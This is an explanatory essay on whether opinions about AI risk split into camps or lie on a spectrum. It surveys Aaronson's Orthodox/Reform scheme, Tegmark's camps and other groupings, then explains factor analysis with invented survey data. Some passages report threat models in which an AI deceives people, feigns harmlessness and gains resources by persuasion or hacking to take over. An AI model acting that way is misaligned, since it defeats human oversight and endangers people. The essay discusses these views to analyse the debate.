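# Do views on AI risk form two camps or a spectrum, and how could factor analysis tell?

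## Where does the question come from, and what would each answer mean?

People who study or build artificial intelligence disagree about how dangerous it is. Some expect it to kill everyone, and others think worrying about it is a waste of money. Observers often sort these people into camps. Whether the camps exist is an empirical matter that depends on how people's answers to many questions correlate and on whether people form separate groups. Factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few unobserved quantities behind many correlated answers, can help with the first part.

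Four terms recur in the dispute. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do practically any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Alignment is the problem of getting very capable AI to act in accord with human values, and the field that works on it. Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People would have no time to correct mistakes if this took days, but a good deal if it took decades. P(doom) is a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, though the exact wording varies by survey. The term began as slang, but in 2023 the majority leader of the US Senate opened a forum on AI by asking the guests for their P(doom), according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), which attended.

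### Orthodox and Reform

In November 2022, Scott Aaronson's blog post *Reform AI Alignment* divided people who worry about AI into two denominations. Aaronson is a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and he was then about halfway through a year at the AI company OpenAI. Critics often called AI alignment a religion, and he replied that, if so, it had grown large enough to have a Reform branch. His examples of the "Orthodox" branch were MIRI and its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that AI may destroy humanity. He counted himself among the "Reform", along with a large share of the safety researchers in universities and companies. He then listed eight points on which the two branches disagree.

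| | Subject | Orthodox | Reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What decides the outcome | A small set of engineers, within ten or twenty years; other crises matter only through them | AI is one danger to civilization among several, and they feed one another |
| 2 | Public outreach | Of little use, since most people will not grasp the problem | Close to a moral duty |
| 3 | Main threat | An AI with alien goals that deceives people while it prepares to destroy them | At least as much, bad people with powerful AI as a weapon |
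| 4 | Research on existing systems | Of limited interest, since their dangers are trivial beside what is coming | One of the few ways to learn which safety ideas work |
| 5 | Takeoff speed | From harmless-looking to murderous in hours or days ("FOOM") | A disaster visible decades ahead that nobody manages to prevent |
| 6 | "Pivotal act": one drastic step that stops anyone from building a misaligned AI | A frequent topic and a live hope | Might bring on the very disaster |
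| 7 | Mainstream science | Too slow, so its norms have to go | An ally that the field must win over |
| 8 | Power of sheer intelligence | Enough to get hold of any physical resources a takeover needs | Limited: an AI would first need electricity, machinery and probably human allies |

Aaronson called the list incomplete and asked readers what he had missed. Among those who replied, Davide Orsucci proposed P(doom) as the dividing line, with Yudkowsky close to certainty and the philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice*, at about 10 percent. Aaronson put the chance of human extinction within a century, from any cause, at one in six or higher, and later in the thread declined to give a number for doom from unaligned AI alone. He also added a ninth contrast, that Reform people keep trying to explain the basics to those who find them ridiculous, while Orthodox people no longer care whether anyone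 finds them ridiculous.

The scheme has no place for people who accept neither branch. One commenter, Hyman Rosen, held that both branches were wrong because the risk does not exist. Another, Ferenc Huszar, wished for a secular movement. Six months later, even the scheme's inventor used three parts. In *Reform AI Alignment*, the slides for a talk, Aaronson (2023) set "Reform" beside AI ethics, with its fear of dystopia, and AI alignment, with its fear of extinction. He advised all three to start wherever progress is possible.

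### Six to two, and five to two

The most useful reply came on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good, where a user had linked the post and asked whether its framing helped or hurt. Milan Weibel objected to the labels. Separately, Weibel doubted that opinions on AI risk fall into two clusters, and was unsure even that they lie along a spectrum, a single scale along which people are spread without a gap. For there to be a spectrum, Weibel wrote, factor analysis would have to produce a good general factor, meaning one unobserved quantity that accounts for most of the correlation among answers to many statements. Weibel thought it might, but only weakly. As an illustration, Weibel reported agreeing with one column on six of the contrasts and with the other on two.

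A count like that from one person cannot show whether there are two camps. If someone with no worldview settled each of the eight contrasts by tossing a coin, a split of six to two or more lopsided would still turn up in 74 of the 256 possible outcomes, or 29 percent. If there are two camps, and members side with their own column three times in four, six to two is the most likely split for each member. Distinguishing between these cases takes many people's answers.

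A commenter on Aaronson's original post, Ilio, sensibly invited everyone to count which side they took on each contrast. Ilio came out Reform on five, Orthodox on two (public outreach and mainstream science) and neither on research with existing systems. Hardly anyone else gave a full tally, but several commenters described where they stood. Miquel Ramirez claimed to be 90 percent Reform. Adam Treat and a commenter called Pipsterate also sided with Reform, and Connor Flexman leaned that way on many points, at least compared with his friends. Mitchell Porter guessed that he was "some version of 'Orthodox'", and John Lawrence Aspden presented himself as an elder of the ultra-Orthodox church. Another commenter, manorba, suspected that a superhuman AI would wipe everyone out but declined the Orthodox label because, in manorba's view, all this was science fiction for now.

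These commenters are not a representative sample, since they read the blog of a man who had just declared for Reform and chose to respond. Readers who straddle the two columns have more reason to comment than readers who fit one perfectly, so mixed cases may well be over-represented. Flexman complained that the Orthodox column made its holders sound overconfident and elitist, and that wording gives wavering readers a reason to choose Reform. Several contrasts also combine two separate claims. For example, a person can think that a few engineers will decide everything and still be very worried about climate change.

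Another commenter, Michael M., saw "a spectrum of beliefs" in practice. A commenter who signed only as "I" thought something like a cluster of people who expect doom does exist, but that Aaronson's contrasts "don't cut between the clusters, but through them," since many people who worry about AI don't think humanity is doomed and are still wary of public campaigns. Ilio pointed out that a fixed list of questions conveniently reduces complicated thoughts to a simple frame but can hide other frames that are just as interesting. Any survey has this problem, because its statements limit the patterns it can find.

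### Does the Orthodox column describe anyone?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked on the forecast *AI 2027*, answered for the Orthodox side. He accepted contrasts 1 to 4 as slanted but basically right, and argued that the Orthodox view of them is correct. He called contrasts 5 to 8 unfair. He wrote that Yudkowsky had often spoken of a takeoff of as much as six months, and that he himself expected anything from a few months to a few years. He said Orthodox people do fear that a pivotal act would backfire, but also think that without one somebody will build a misaligned AGI. They would love to have the support of mainstream scientists, but doubt that it would come in time. They agree that an AI needs electricity and machinery, but expect it to get both easily by pretending to be harmless and then using persuasion or hacking.

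Aaronson thought these were quibbles that didn't change the basic axes of disagreement. For contrast 5, he suggested a clearer test that counts a takeoff of a year or less as FOOM, a decade or more as the opposite, and anything in between as undecided. Part of the dispute is about the historical record and remains unresolved. In *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026* (2026), a LessWrong forum discussion, one participant recalled a picture of AI improving itself to dominance within days or months, and noted that people now describe this as a possibility MIRI had never ruled out rather than as its forecast. The discussion also cites an early paper by Yudkowsky as openly undecided about takeoff speed.

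If Kokotajlo is right, half of the table contrasts Reform with a position that few people hold. In a survey that used Aaronson's wording, hardly any respondents would then give the Orthodox answer on those four items, whether views form two camps or a spectrum.

After Aaronson explained what he meant by contrast 2, Kokotajlo wrote a second reply in which he moved himself and Yudkowsky to the Reform side of it. He wrote that Reform would be right about nearly everything if superhuman AGI were a hundred years off, and that he would join Reform if he were confident that takeoff would last more than a decade. Aaronson also said what would bring him closer to the other side. In an interview with Filan (2023), he granted that if AI jumped in one step from today's harmless systems to machines that secretly plot against people, he would tend to agree with Yudkowsky that humanity was doomed. He thinks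 AI is more likely to learn to deceive gradually, and badly at first, so that researchers can watch and respond. Two commenters had already identified contrast 5 as the one from which the others follow.

### Contrasts that moved

Contrast 2 has since nearly reversed. In 2022 the Orthodox were supposed to think little of public outreach. MIRI then announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research, partly because the public and policymakers had received its arguments better than it expected. A few months later, MIRI's *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (2024) gave the institute's objective as persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. By June 2026 MIRI was running a daily news channel for general readers and had argued for a global halt in the Washington newspaper The Hill (MIRI, *Announcing*, 2026). The moderates are now the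 ones who worry about tone. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, on a book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president Nate Soares, describes incrementalists who want to keep good relations with industry and government, and a MIRI that thinks the public may be ready to rise up if somebody states the case plainly.

MIRI changed its position on outreach without becoming less afraid of AI. So a survey in 2022 might have found that people who expect doom think little of outreach, and the same survey today might find the reverse. MIRI is only one institute, but its change suggests that the correlation between two opinions can depend on the year of the survey.

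An individual's views can also shift more on some questions than on others. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 post about the book of that name, Aaronson urged readers to shift toward Yudkowsky's beliefs, said he had done so himself, and called on governments to be far more cautious. But his view on contrast 8 stayed roughly the same. When the book's imaginary AI releases nanotechnology that devours the surface of the earth within days, part of him still protests that there must be practical bottlenecks.

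### Four shapes that opinion could have

To get beyond anecdotes one needs statement-agreement data: a table with one row per person and one column per statement, recording how far each person agrees with each statement. Surveys usually record this on an agreement scale, for instance from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Here are four statements for an invented survey:

- A: Takeoff will last less than a year.
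- B: An AI could seize power with little human help.
- C: Campaigners should put public outreach ahead of technical research.
- D: Voters should decide how fast AI develops.

Eight invented people answer them in four imaginary worlds. Each cell gives one person's answers to A, B, C and D, in that order.

| Person | Two camps | One spectrum | Two independent dimensions | No structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
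| 1 | 1 1 1 2 | 2 1 1 1 | 1 1 3 2 | 1 2 2 3 |
| 2 | 1 2 2 1 | 2 1 2 2 | 2 1 4 5 | 2 5 3 4 |
| 3 | 2 1 2 1 | 2 2 3 2 | 2 3 2 3 | 2 3 5 2 |
| 4 | 2 2 1 2 | 3 3 3 2 | 3 2 1 1 | 3 2 4 5 |
| 5 | 4 4 5 4 | 3 3 3 4 | 3 4 5 5 | 3 4 2 1 |
| 6 | 4 5 4 5 | 4 4 3 4 | 4 3 4 3 | 4 1 3 2 |
| 7 | 5 4 4 5 | 4 5 4 4 | 4 5 2 1 | 4 3 1 4 |
| 8 | 5 5 5 4 | 4 5 5 5 | 5 5 3 4 | 5 4 4 3 |

Correlation measures how closely the answers to two statements rise and fall together. It runs from −1 (when one goes up the other goes down, in perfect step) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (perfect step in the same direction). For statements A and B, with ā and b̄ as the average answers, the formula is

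r = Σ(a − ā)(b − b̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(b − b̄)²]

where each sum runs over all the people. In the world of two camps both averages are 3, the top line comes to 18 and each sum of squares to 20, so r = 18/20 = 0.9. Someone there who expects a fast takeoff almost always thinks that an AI could seize power, too.

A camp is a group of people with similar answers, separated from other groups by a range of opinion that few people hold. In the two-camp world, persons 1 to 4 have average answers between 1.25 and 1.75, and persons 5 to 8 have averages between 4.25 and 4.75. Nobody falls in between, although the overall average is 3. If real opinion looks like this, a label like Aaronson's is useful because I can guess all four of a person's answers from their camp.

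In the spectrum case, the averages rise from 1.25 to 4.75 in steps of half a point. One could still split the group between persons 4 and 5, but person 4 is only half a point from person 5 and 1.5 points from person 1, who is on the same side of the split. Someone else could just as reasonably draw the line elsewhere. Words like "more worried" and "less worried" would therefore describe such a population better than the names of two camps.

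With two independent dimensions, A correlates with B and C correlates with D (0.82 in each case), but the statements about machines don't correlate with the statements about the public. Describing a person's views then takes two numbers. A single label would mislead, because knowing whether someone fears a fast takeoff doesn't help predict whether they trust voters. With no structure, every correlation is zero, so one would have to ask about each statement separately, and it would be pointless to talk about worldviews.

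The average correlation between statements is 0.88 in the two-camp world and 0.87 in the spectrum world, so the correlations alone could not show which world had the empty middle. Correlations compare the columns of the data, which are the statements, but finding camps requires comparing the rows, which are the people. Camps can also exist when the dimensions are uncorrelated. If people in a world of two independent dimensions crowded into its four corners, they would form four camps, although fear of a fast takeoff would still have no correlation with trust in voters.

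Correlated views are easy to mistake for separate camps. Weibel granted, after reflection, that dividing opinion into two clusters could describe something real, because people's views on different aspects of AI risk correlate. For example, those who expect AGI to come from larger versions of current systems are more excited about safety research on current systems. But such correlations are no reason to expect a gap between groups of people. If beliefs about takeoff speed drive most of the other contrasts, as Kokotajlo's replies suggest, then the answers will correlate strongly whether or not there are camps. Whether there are camps will depend on whether people's estimates of takeoff speed bunch at "months" and "decades" or fill the years in between, which nobody in either discussion measured.

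## Who divides opinion on AI risk into camps, and who objects?

Aaronson's Orthodox and Reform branches are one of many proposed divisions, nearly all based on impressions rather than survey answers. The proposals range from two groups to five. They differ mostly because their authors are sorting different people or asking them a different question.

### To race or not to race

In October 2025, Max Tegmark divided the AI safety community into two camps in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, a post on the LessWrong forum. Tegmark is a professor at MIT and the president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. He wrote that people who consider themselves part of the community had increasingly split over superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms all humans at practically every mental task. In his account, Camp A thinks superintelligence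 is inevitable, because of capitalism or China, for example, so it wants its own company or country to build it first. Camp B opposes the race because it expects such an AI to escape control, entrench a tyranny or kill everyone. Camp A tends to favor voluntary commitments by companies, while Camp B tends to want binding standards, like the rule that a medicine must pass clinical trials before it can be sold.

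Tegmark had in mind a test based on two public statements. The first, a single sentence published in 2023, said that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* lists among its signatories the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei) and two pioneers of modern AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In 2025 Tegmark's institute published the second, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it. Hinton and Bengio signed again. Tegmark invited the head of every leading US AI company to sign, but none did.

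A signature is a poor measure of belief, though. Someone at one of the top companies told Tegmark that he would sign if he didn't fear for his career. A reader of Tegmark's post, who had signed in 2023, liked the clause about scientists but distrusted the one about public support. The blogger Zvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, attacked the statement but said he would have kept quiet if it had simply opposed ever building superintelligence. Ball objected to the "until proven safe" part because he couldn't see how existing research would continue under it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed, had assumed that this part was there to please people like Ball.

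### Three groups, four groups, five groups

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum sorts experts into doomers, worriers and dismissers. Doomers think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, and often put P(doom) above 95 percent. Many of them believe that intelligence has some secret ingredient, and that an AI which acquires it will surpass humans almost at once. Dismissers think the risk should play no part in policy. Worriers are everyone else, and their estimates of P(doom) range from below 0.1 percent to above 90 percent.

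With a range like that, the worriers are hardly a camp in the sense of people with similar answers. They also disagree about what to do. Some want to push ahead with AGI research to learn how to align it, and others call that reckless. The dismissers are just as mixed. Some expect AGI to be far off, some expect alignment to be easy, and others grant that the problem may be serious but think every proposed remedy is worse. Someone in that last group could have the same P(doom) as a worrier.

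*Five clusters of alignment researchers*, by Richard Ngo, covers only the safety field. The MIRI cluster, with Yudkowsky at its center, thinks doom very likely because it expects AIs to deceive people and seize power. The structural risk cluster also thinks doom more likely than not, but worries about whole systems, such as many AIs interacting. The Constellation cluster, named after a shared office, is more optimistic than either. The prosaic cluster trusts experiments on large models and distrusts theory. The mainstream cluster works most like ordinary machine-learning researchers and tends to fear misuse more than misalignment. Ngo guesses that the five are about equal in size, and warns that any such division loses a lot of information.

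The scheme that looks most like a measurement came out of a fellowship on using AI to help people reason. One of the fellows picked about 50 Twitter accounts by hand and used data on who follows whom to find other influential ones. An AI then scored how much each account discussed AI. The fellow left out organizations and anyone with more than 300,000 followers, and collected some 400,000 posts from the top 740 or so accounts. An AI summarized each account's views, and the summaries formed the basis for five groups:

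- The "pragmatic safety establishment" expects AGI within ten years and thinks good institutions and engineering can manage the danger.
- The "high P(doom)ers" want an international halt.
- The "frontier capability maximizers" want to build AGI by making models bigger, and to fix safety problems along the way.
- The "open source democratizers" fear a few companies with too much power.
- The "paradigm skeptics" doubt that current methods lead to AGI and care more about present harms.

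These types are recognizable, but they are weak evidence of separate groups. An AI that condenses hundreds of posts into a short summary probably drops hedges and exceptions, which would make people look more typical than they are. People also tend to follow accounts they agree with, so the choice of the first 50 affects who else is included. Clustering software also returns groups even when the data contain none.

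In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen defines a tribe by its shared institutions as much as by its beliefs. Its members also have camaraderie and things like common funders, annual events and online forums. Justen, who works at a journalism center funded by a major donor to AI safety, identifies four current tribes in the US: AI safety, a left-leaning coalition against AI that grew out of research on bias, the "Tech Right" that wants AI built fast and without regulation, and the part of Donald Trump's base that distrusts big technology companies. Justen doesn't count supporters of the view that AI is a "normal technology" as a tribe, however clear that view is, because nobody holds conferences or spends millions to promote it.

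| Groups | Population | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Camp A, Camp B | People who identify with AI safety | Whether to race to superintelligence |
| Doomers, worriers, dismissers | Experts in general | Mostly how likely disaster is |
| MIRI, structural risk, Constellation, prosaic, mainstream | Alignment researchers | What would cause disaster, and how to do research |
| Pragmatic safety, high P(doom), capability maximizers, open source, paradigm skeptics | About 740 Twitter accounts | AI-written summaries of their posts |
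| AI safety, left-leaning critics, Tech Right, Trump's base | US political and online movements | Beliefs, friendships, money and events |

The number of camps depends heavily on the population studied. A study of alignment researchers alone would find no dismissers, and Ngo's five clusters would shrink to one or two in a study of the whole country. Writers on the wider debate mostly divide it between AI safety and AI ethics, the field concerned with harms such as bias and surveillance. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) calls these two "often opposing camps" and notes that people sometimes count alignment as a third camp and sometimes as part of either. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) divides the debate into three groups. Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), reports two worldviews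 among AI experts. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the US broadcaster NPR, describes a range of competing voices rather than two opposing sides.

### The same people in different groups

People who share a group in one of these schemes can be separated in another, which suggests that the schemes don't describe the same camps. Dario Amodei and Yoshua Bengio both signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and both would be worriers in the three-way scheme. But Bengio wants a ban on superintelligence for now, while Tegmark puts Amodei in Camp A. The two would agree on a question about the danger but disagree on one about what to do.

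Holden Karnofsky once ran Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work in the effective altruism movement. In 2012 he published a sharp critique of Yudkowsky's institute. According to Justen, he later came to take the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously, and his foundation has given more than $530 million to AI safety. Ngo put him in the Constellation cluster and Amodei in the prosaic one. In January 2025 Karnofsky joined Amodei's company, Anthropic, which many people close to Yudkowsky regard as part of the problem.

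Steve Bannon, formerly Trump's strategist, and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren seldom agree, but in July 2025 both opposed a measure that would have punished states for regulating AI. The Senate rejected it 99 to 1. A few months later Bannon signed the superintelligence statement. Chase Hardin's (2026) press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists him next to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. More than 50,000 people had signed the statement by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

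### The case for camps

Some decisions have only two options. A company either trains the next model or doesn't, and a person with evenly balanced doubts still has to sign or not sign. One of Tegmark's readers pointed out that people who never want superintelligence and people who want it only once it is safe make the same demands today. They are therefore on the same side in the present dispute, though they may disagree later.

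People also act in groups. TsviBT, the most insistent defender of camps in that discussion, said he was describing clusters of people and organizations rather than positions. In his view, each camp gains and directs money, jobs, parties and public attention more or less as a unit. Someone who works for one side, and whose friends all do too, strengthens it even if their own opinions are mixed.

Some disagreements seem too deep for a halfway position. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI starts to improve itself and soon transforms the world. The same month the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published an essay arguing that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* team calls its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic".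 In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss why it is hard to find a middle ground with *AI 2027*, and how hard it is to understand one worldview while committed to another.

All this shows that sides exist, but not that the region between them is empty. A yes-or-no decision, like an election, splits any population in two, even one whose views form a smooth spectrum. The argument from money and jobs is better because people pick up views from colleagues, which might make opinions cluster. But this is a prediction about what a survey would find, and TsviBT offered no survey.

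### The case against

Many people who agree with parts of both sides replied to Tegmark. One was annoyed that he seemed to miss what they saw as an obvious position, which was to try for global coordination, invest in safety in case that fails, and not expect a relatively responsible company to stop alone. A member of the campaign group PauseAI identified with Camp B but sympathized with the version of themselves who would have ended up in Camp A. Another proposed a Group C for people so unsure whether anyone can stop the race or align superintelligence that they want both efforts adequately funded.

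TsviBT replied that Group C was fake, since most people who claim to belong to it support the race. Asked for prominent members, his opponent pointed to staff at Open Philanthropy, which funds both technical research and efforts toward international agreements. Another participant had spent money promoting Yudkowsky's book but also did alignment research on the assumption that the race would continue, and he asked whether that made him a fake member. TsviBT conceded that he might believe this participant was genuine, but wanted to see how he acted when power was at stake. TsviBT was trying to find out whom people side with under pressure, while most of the others were discussing what people believe. The two can differ, because someone with mixed beliefs can still spend a career working for one side.

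*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply posted within days, turns the two camps into two plans: stop the race by international agreement, or make superintelligence go well even if the race continues. Someone can support both. According to the post, the second plan gets far more money, so even someone with more hope for it may do more good by giving an extra dollar to the first.

A small poll of LessWrong readers suggests that support for pausing AI depends heavily on the conditions. Support was strongest for pausing now if the whole world did so, and there was almost none for one country or company pausing alone. There was strong opposition to never building AGI. Only about 30 people voted, so the percentages mean little. But someone who supports a global pause and opposes a unilateral one would be put in a different camp depending on which question a survey included.

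Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) make the fullest published argument against two camps in *Views on AI aren't binary*, where they call the split between AI ethics and AI alignment a false binary. They list other questions on which people differ, such as whether open-source models will be dangerous and whether AI companies hold undemocratic power. They write that positions on these questions may correlate with the ethics–alignment divide, but that many people hold combinations that fit neither stereotype. They also grant that arguments about urgency and money may follow from one root disagreement, over how likely AI is to escape control. Even so, a common root, like takeoff speed in Aaronson's list, could make answers correlate without producing camps.

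One piece of evidence does suggest that few experts hold a middle position. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sorted 209 conclusions that experts had drawn about existential risk into 106 pessimistic, 87 optimistic and only 16 neutral ones (8 percent). By comparison, 34 percent of conclusions about AI's effect on human relationships were neutral. But the paper counted conclusions rather than people, and an undecided expert may offer no conclusion to count. Some speakers also drew both kinds of conclusion. In 40 of the 9,222 possible pairings of an optimistic conclusion with a pessimistic one, both came from the same speaker.

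### What the opponents agreed on

In July 2025 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a two-day workshop, where members of the *AI 2027* and normal-technology teams looked for strong disagreements about the near future. To their surprise they failed to find any. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, then drafted a joint essay, which both teams reworked until it represented their views. The result, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, came out that November. "Strong AGI" in it means AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, only faster and more cheaply. They agreed on eleven points:

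1. Until strong AGI exists, AI is a normal technology: mostly a tool, which spreads through the economy gradually.
2. Strong AGI would not be normal at all if it arrived within the next decade.
3. AI will probably match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks (standard tests of AI) within a few years.
4. AI may still fail at chores like booking a flight at the end of 2029, and strong AGI will probably not arrive before that year.
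5. AI will matter at least as much as the internet.
6. Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.
7. Current AIs should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons.
8. Developers should be open about safety measures, accept independent audits and protect whistleblowers.
9. Governments need enough expertise to follow what the industry is doing.
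10. It is generally good for AI products to spread through the economy.
11. Rapid AI self-improvement in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it.

Some of the agreement is weak. The *AI 2027* authors barely accepted the fourth point, since their median dates for strong AGI were then between 2030 and 2035. On the third, Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmark scores reveal little about real jobs, and expect humans to outperform the best AIs at many jobs for at least 50 years. On the sixth, the *AI 2027* authors expect other safeguards to fail against strong AGI if alignment fails. The essay also represents the views of only a handful of people, all of whom were willing to write it.

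In the first two of the eleven points, both teams accept that the world stays fairly normal without strong AGI and stops being normal if strong AGI comes soon, but they still disagree about whether it will. Their answers would be similar in a survey made up of the eleven points and very different in a survey about the 2030s. Both results would be accurate, but neither would show how many people hold views between theirs.

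### Does naming camps create them?

Weibel worried more that naming Aaronson's two clusters would create them than that they didn't already exist. Once somebody names two examples, people's opinions may drift toward the nearer one. Weibel wrote that this could happen without any tribal feeling, because the named positions come to mind more easily. Suppose people's worry ranges evenly from 0 to 10, and a popular post names examples at 2 and 8. If everyone moves a tenth of the way toward the nearer example, a small gap opens between 4.7 and 5.3. If everyone moves halfway, nobody remains between 3.5 and 6.5. A survey would then find two camps that the labels had created. Weibel also feared that people would argue about positions on the line between the two examples and neglect everything off it.

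Weibel cited a LessWrong comment by xarkn, who objected to Aaronson's choice of words. xarkn argued that "Orthodox" makes one side sound rigid, that "Reform" makes the other sound like a repair of something defective, and that Aaronson joined the Reform side in the same post in which he invented it. xarkn thought this looked like a good way to wage ideological warfare but a poor way to find the truth. Another reader of the Forum thread was less worried, and thought it was progress that outsiders who had imagined a single camp would now imagine two, and that insiders would notice that they agreed with each side on something.

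Tegmark's title drew the same complaint. Raemon thought Tegmark's division was roughly real and worth knowing about, but worried about "reifying the groups more into existence". Asking people which side they are on encourages them to think in sides, when one could ask what they believe about racing. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* warns more specifically that sincere people who work on safety inside the race will move closer to colleagues who are in it for status, and away from the pessimists they could cooperate with.

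The best reply is that vague unity can hide a conflict. One commenter welcomed the 2025 statement because it broke up an alliance between people who want to prevent superintelligence and people who want to build it. If the second group is about to get everyone killed, being polite about labels should not be a priority. TsviBT compared talk of nuanced views to saying that the statisticians who denied that smoking causes cancer had nuanced views. This is a strong argument for naming the disputed policy but a weaker one for sorting people, since a campaigner can oppose the race to superintelligence without saying who belongs to which camp.

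Some people do seem to use the labels to sort themselves. The person who copied *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* to the Effective Altruism Forum added that they no longer really thought of themselves as part of effective altruism, because most of its money and influence was in Camp A. This is only one person, who may already have been leaving the movement.

Bristow and colleagues cite research on political conflict that treats sorting, the merging of many opinions into mutually exclusive groups, as a risk factor for escalation. Sorting removes what they call surprising validators, people who agree with the other side on some issue and so help each side understand the other. They think the media overstate the quarrel between ethics and alignment, and that this stereotype could become self-fulfilling. They saw little sorting by party so far; both left and right include people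 who fear uncontrollable AI and people who don't. The Senate's 99–1 vote is consistent with this.

Another participant in the fellowship that sorted the Twitter accounts had an AI extract claims from 10,000 posts each on Bluesky, which leans left, and Truth Social, which leans right. The AI rated 64 percent of the Bluesky claims "very negative" about AI, against 15 percent on Truth Social, but users of both networks distrusted technology billionaires and feared surveillance. The difference may be partly an artifact, since the two sets of posts were filtered differently and people who left Twitter for political reasons are not typical of either party. The comparison also covers only one point in time. Detecting the drift that Weibel feared would require questioning the same people before and after they learned the labels, which none of the critics or defenders of camps did.

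## What does factor analysis do with answers to a list of statements?

Factor analysis works back from correlations to the unobserved factors behind them. It began with Charles Spearman's *General Intelligence* (1904), which compared schoolboys' results in classics, French, English and mathematics, their ear for pitch and their talent for music. Every pair of measures correlated positively, from 0.83 for classics and French down to 0.40 for pitch and music. When Spearman ranked the measures by how strongly they correlated with any one of them, the order was nearly the same each time. He proposed that they all draw on one common ability, some more heavily than others.

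Answers about takeoff speed, regulation and P(doom) might likewise all draw on a single attitude, such as worry about AI.

### One factor behind four answers

Here are four invented statements:

1. AI systems could escape human control.
2. A superintelligent AI would probably pursue goals its makers did not intend.
3. Governments should limit the computing power that companies use to train AI.
4. AI companies should need a license.

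Rescale the answers to each statement so that the average is 0 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 1. The one-factor model then treats each person's answer x to statement i as a sum of two parts:

xᵢ = λᵢF + eᵢ

F is the person's position on the factor, also rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. λᵢ is the statement's loading, which is its correlation with the factor. eᵢ is the part of the answer specific to that statement, including the effect of careless answering. The model assumes that these specific parts are uncorrelated with the factor and with one another.

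Suppose the loadings are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. A person two standard deviations more worried than average should then answer the first statement 1.6 standard deviations above average and the fourth 1.0 above. Their actual answers may differ because part of each answer is peculiar to that statement.

The model makes a strict prediction about correlations. On this scale, the correlation between two statements is the average, over all the people, of the product of their answers:

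r₁₂ = average of (λ₁F + e₁)(λ₂F + e₂)

Multiplying out gives four terms. Three of them contain a peculiar part, and average zero by assumption. The fourth is λ₁λ₂F², and F² averages 1. So r₁₂ = λ₁λ₂, which means that the correlation between two statements is the product of their loadings. For the first two statements it is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The others follow in the same way:

| | Statement 2 | Statement 3 | Statement 4 |
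|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Statement 2 | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Statement 3 | | | 0.30 |

A researcher has to work out the loadings from the correlations alone. The Personality Project's *Constructs, Components, and Factor models*, a textbook chapter, compares this to unscrambling eggs. It is easy in this example, where multiplying 0.56 by 0.48 and dividing by 0.42 gives 0.64, the square of the first loading. With real answers, no set of loadings fits exactly, so software looks for the loadings that come closest to matching all the correlations at once.

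There is also a way to check whether one factor is enough. Four statements can be split into two pairs in three ways, and for each split one can multiply the two correlations:

- r₁₂ × r₃₄ = 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.168
- r₁₃ × r₂₄ = 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.168
- r₁₄ × r₂₃ = 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168

These tetrad products must be equal, because each is the product of all four loadings. In Spearman's table, the products for the four school subjects are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, which are close to equal. Spearman concluded that general intelligence exists. *Factor Analysis* (2013), a chapter of lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, calls this inference fallacious, since other arrangements, such as two separate camps of people, can produce the same correlations. Later researchers gave people larger sets of tests, and the products differed by more than chance could explain. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone then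 allowed for several factors.

The same loadings also determine how accurately a survey can estimate one person's position on the factor. This estimate, called a factor score, is a weighted sum of the person's answers. With these four statements, even the best weights give a score that has a correlation of only 0.89 with the factor.

### When one correlation changes

If the correlation between the third and fourth statements were 0.60 instead of 0.30, the first tetrad product would double to 0.336 while the other two stayed at 0.168, so no set of four loadings could reproduce the table. Fitting a single factor anyway by least squares would give loadings of about 0.70, 0.63, 0.76 and 0.65, which get all six correlations wrong. The limit on computing power, which ranked third before, would now have the highest loading and so look like the best measure of worry about AI.

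A second factor accounts for this. The original loadings stay the same, and only the third and fourth statements load on the new factor, at about 0.55 each. That adds 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.30 to their correlation and doesn't change the other five correlations. Both statements are about regulation, so the second factor might be a general liking for regulation, which people can have without being especially afraid of AI.

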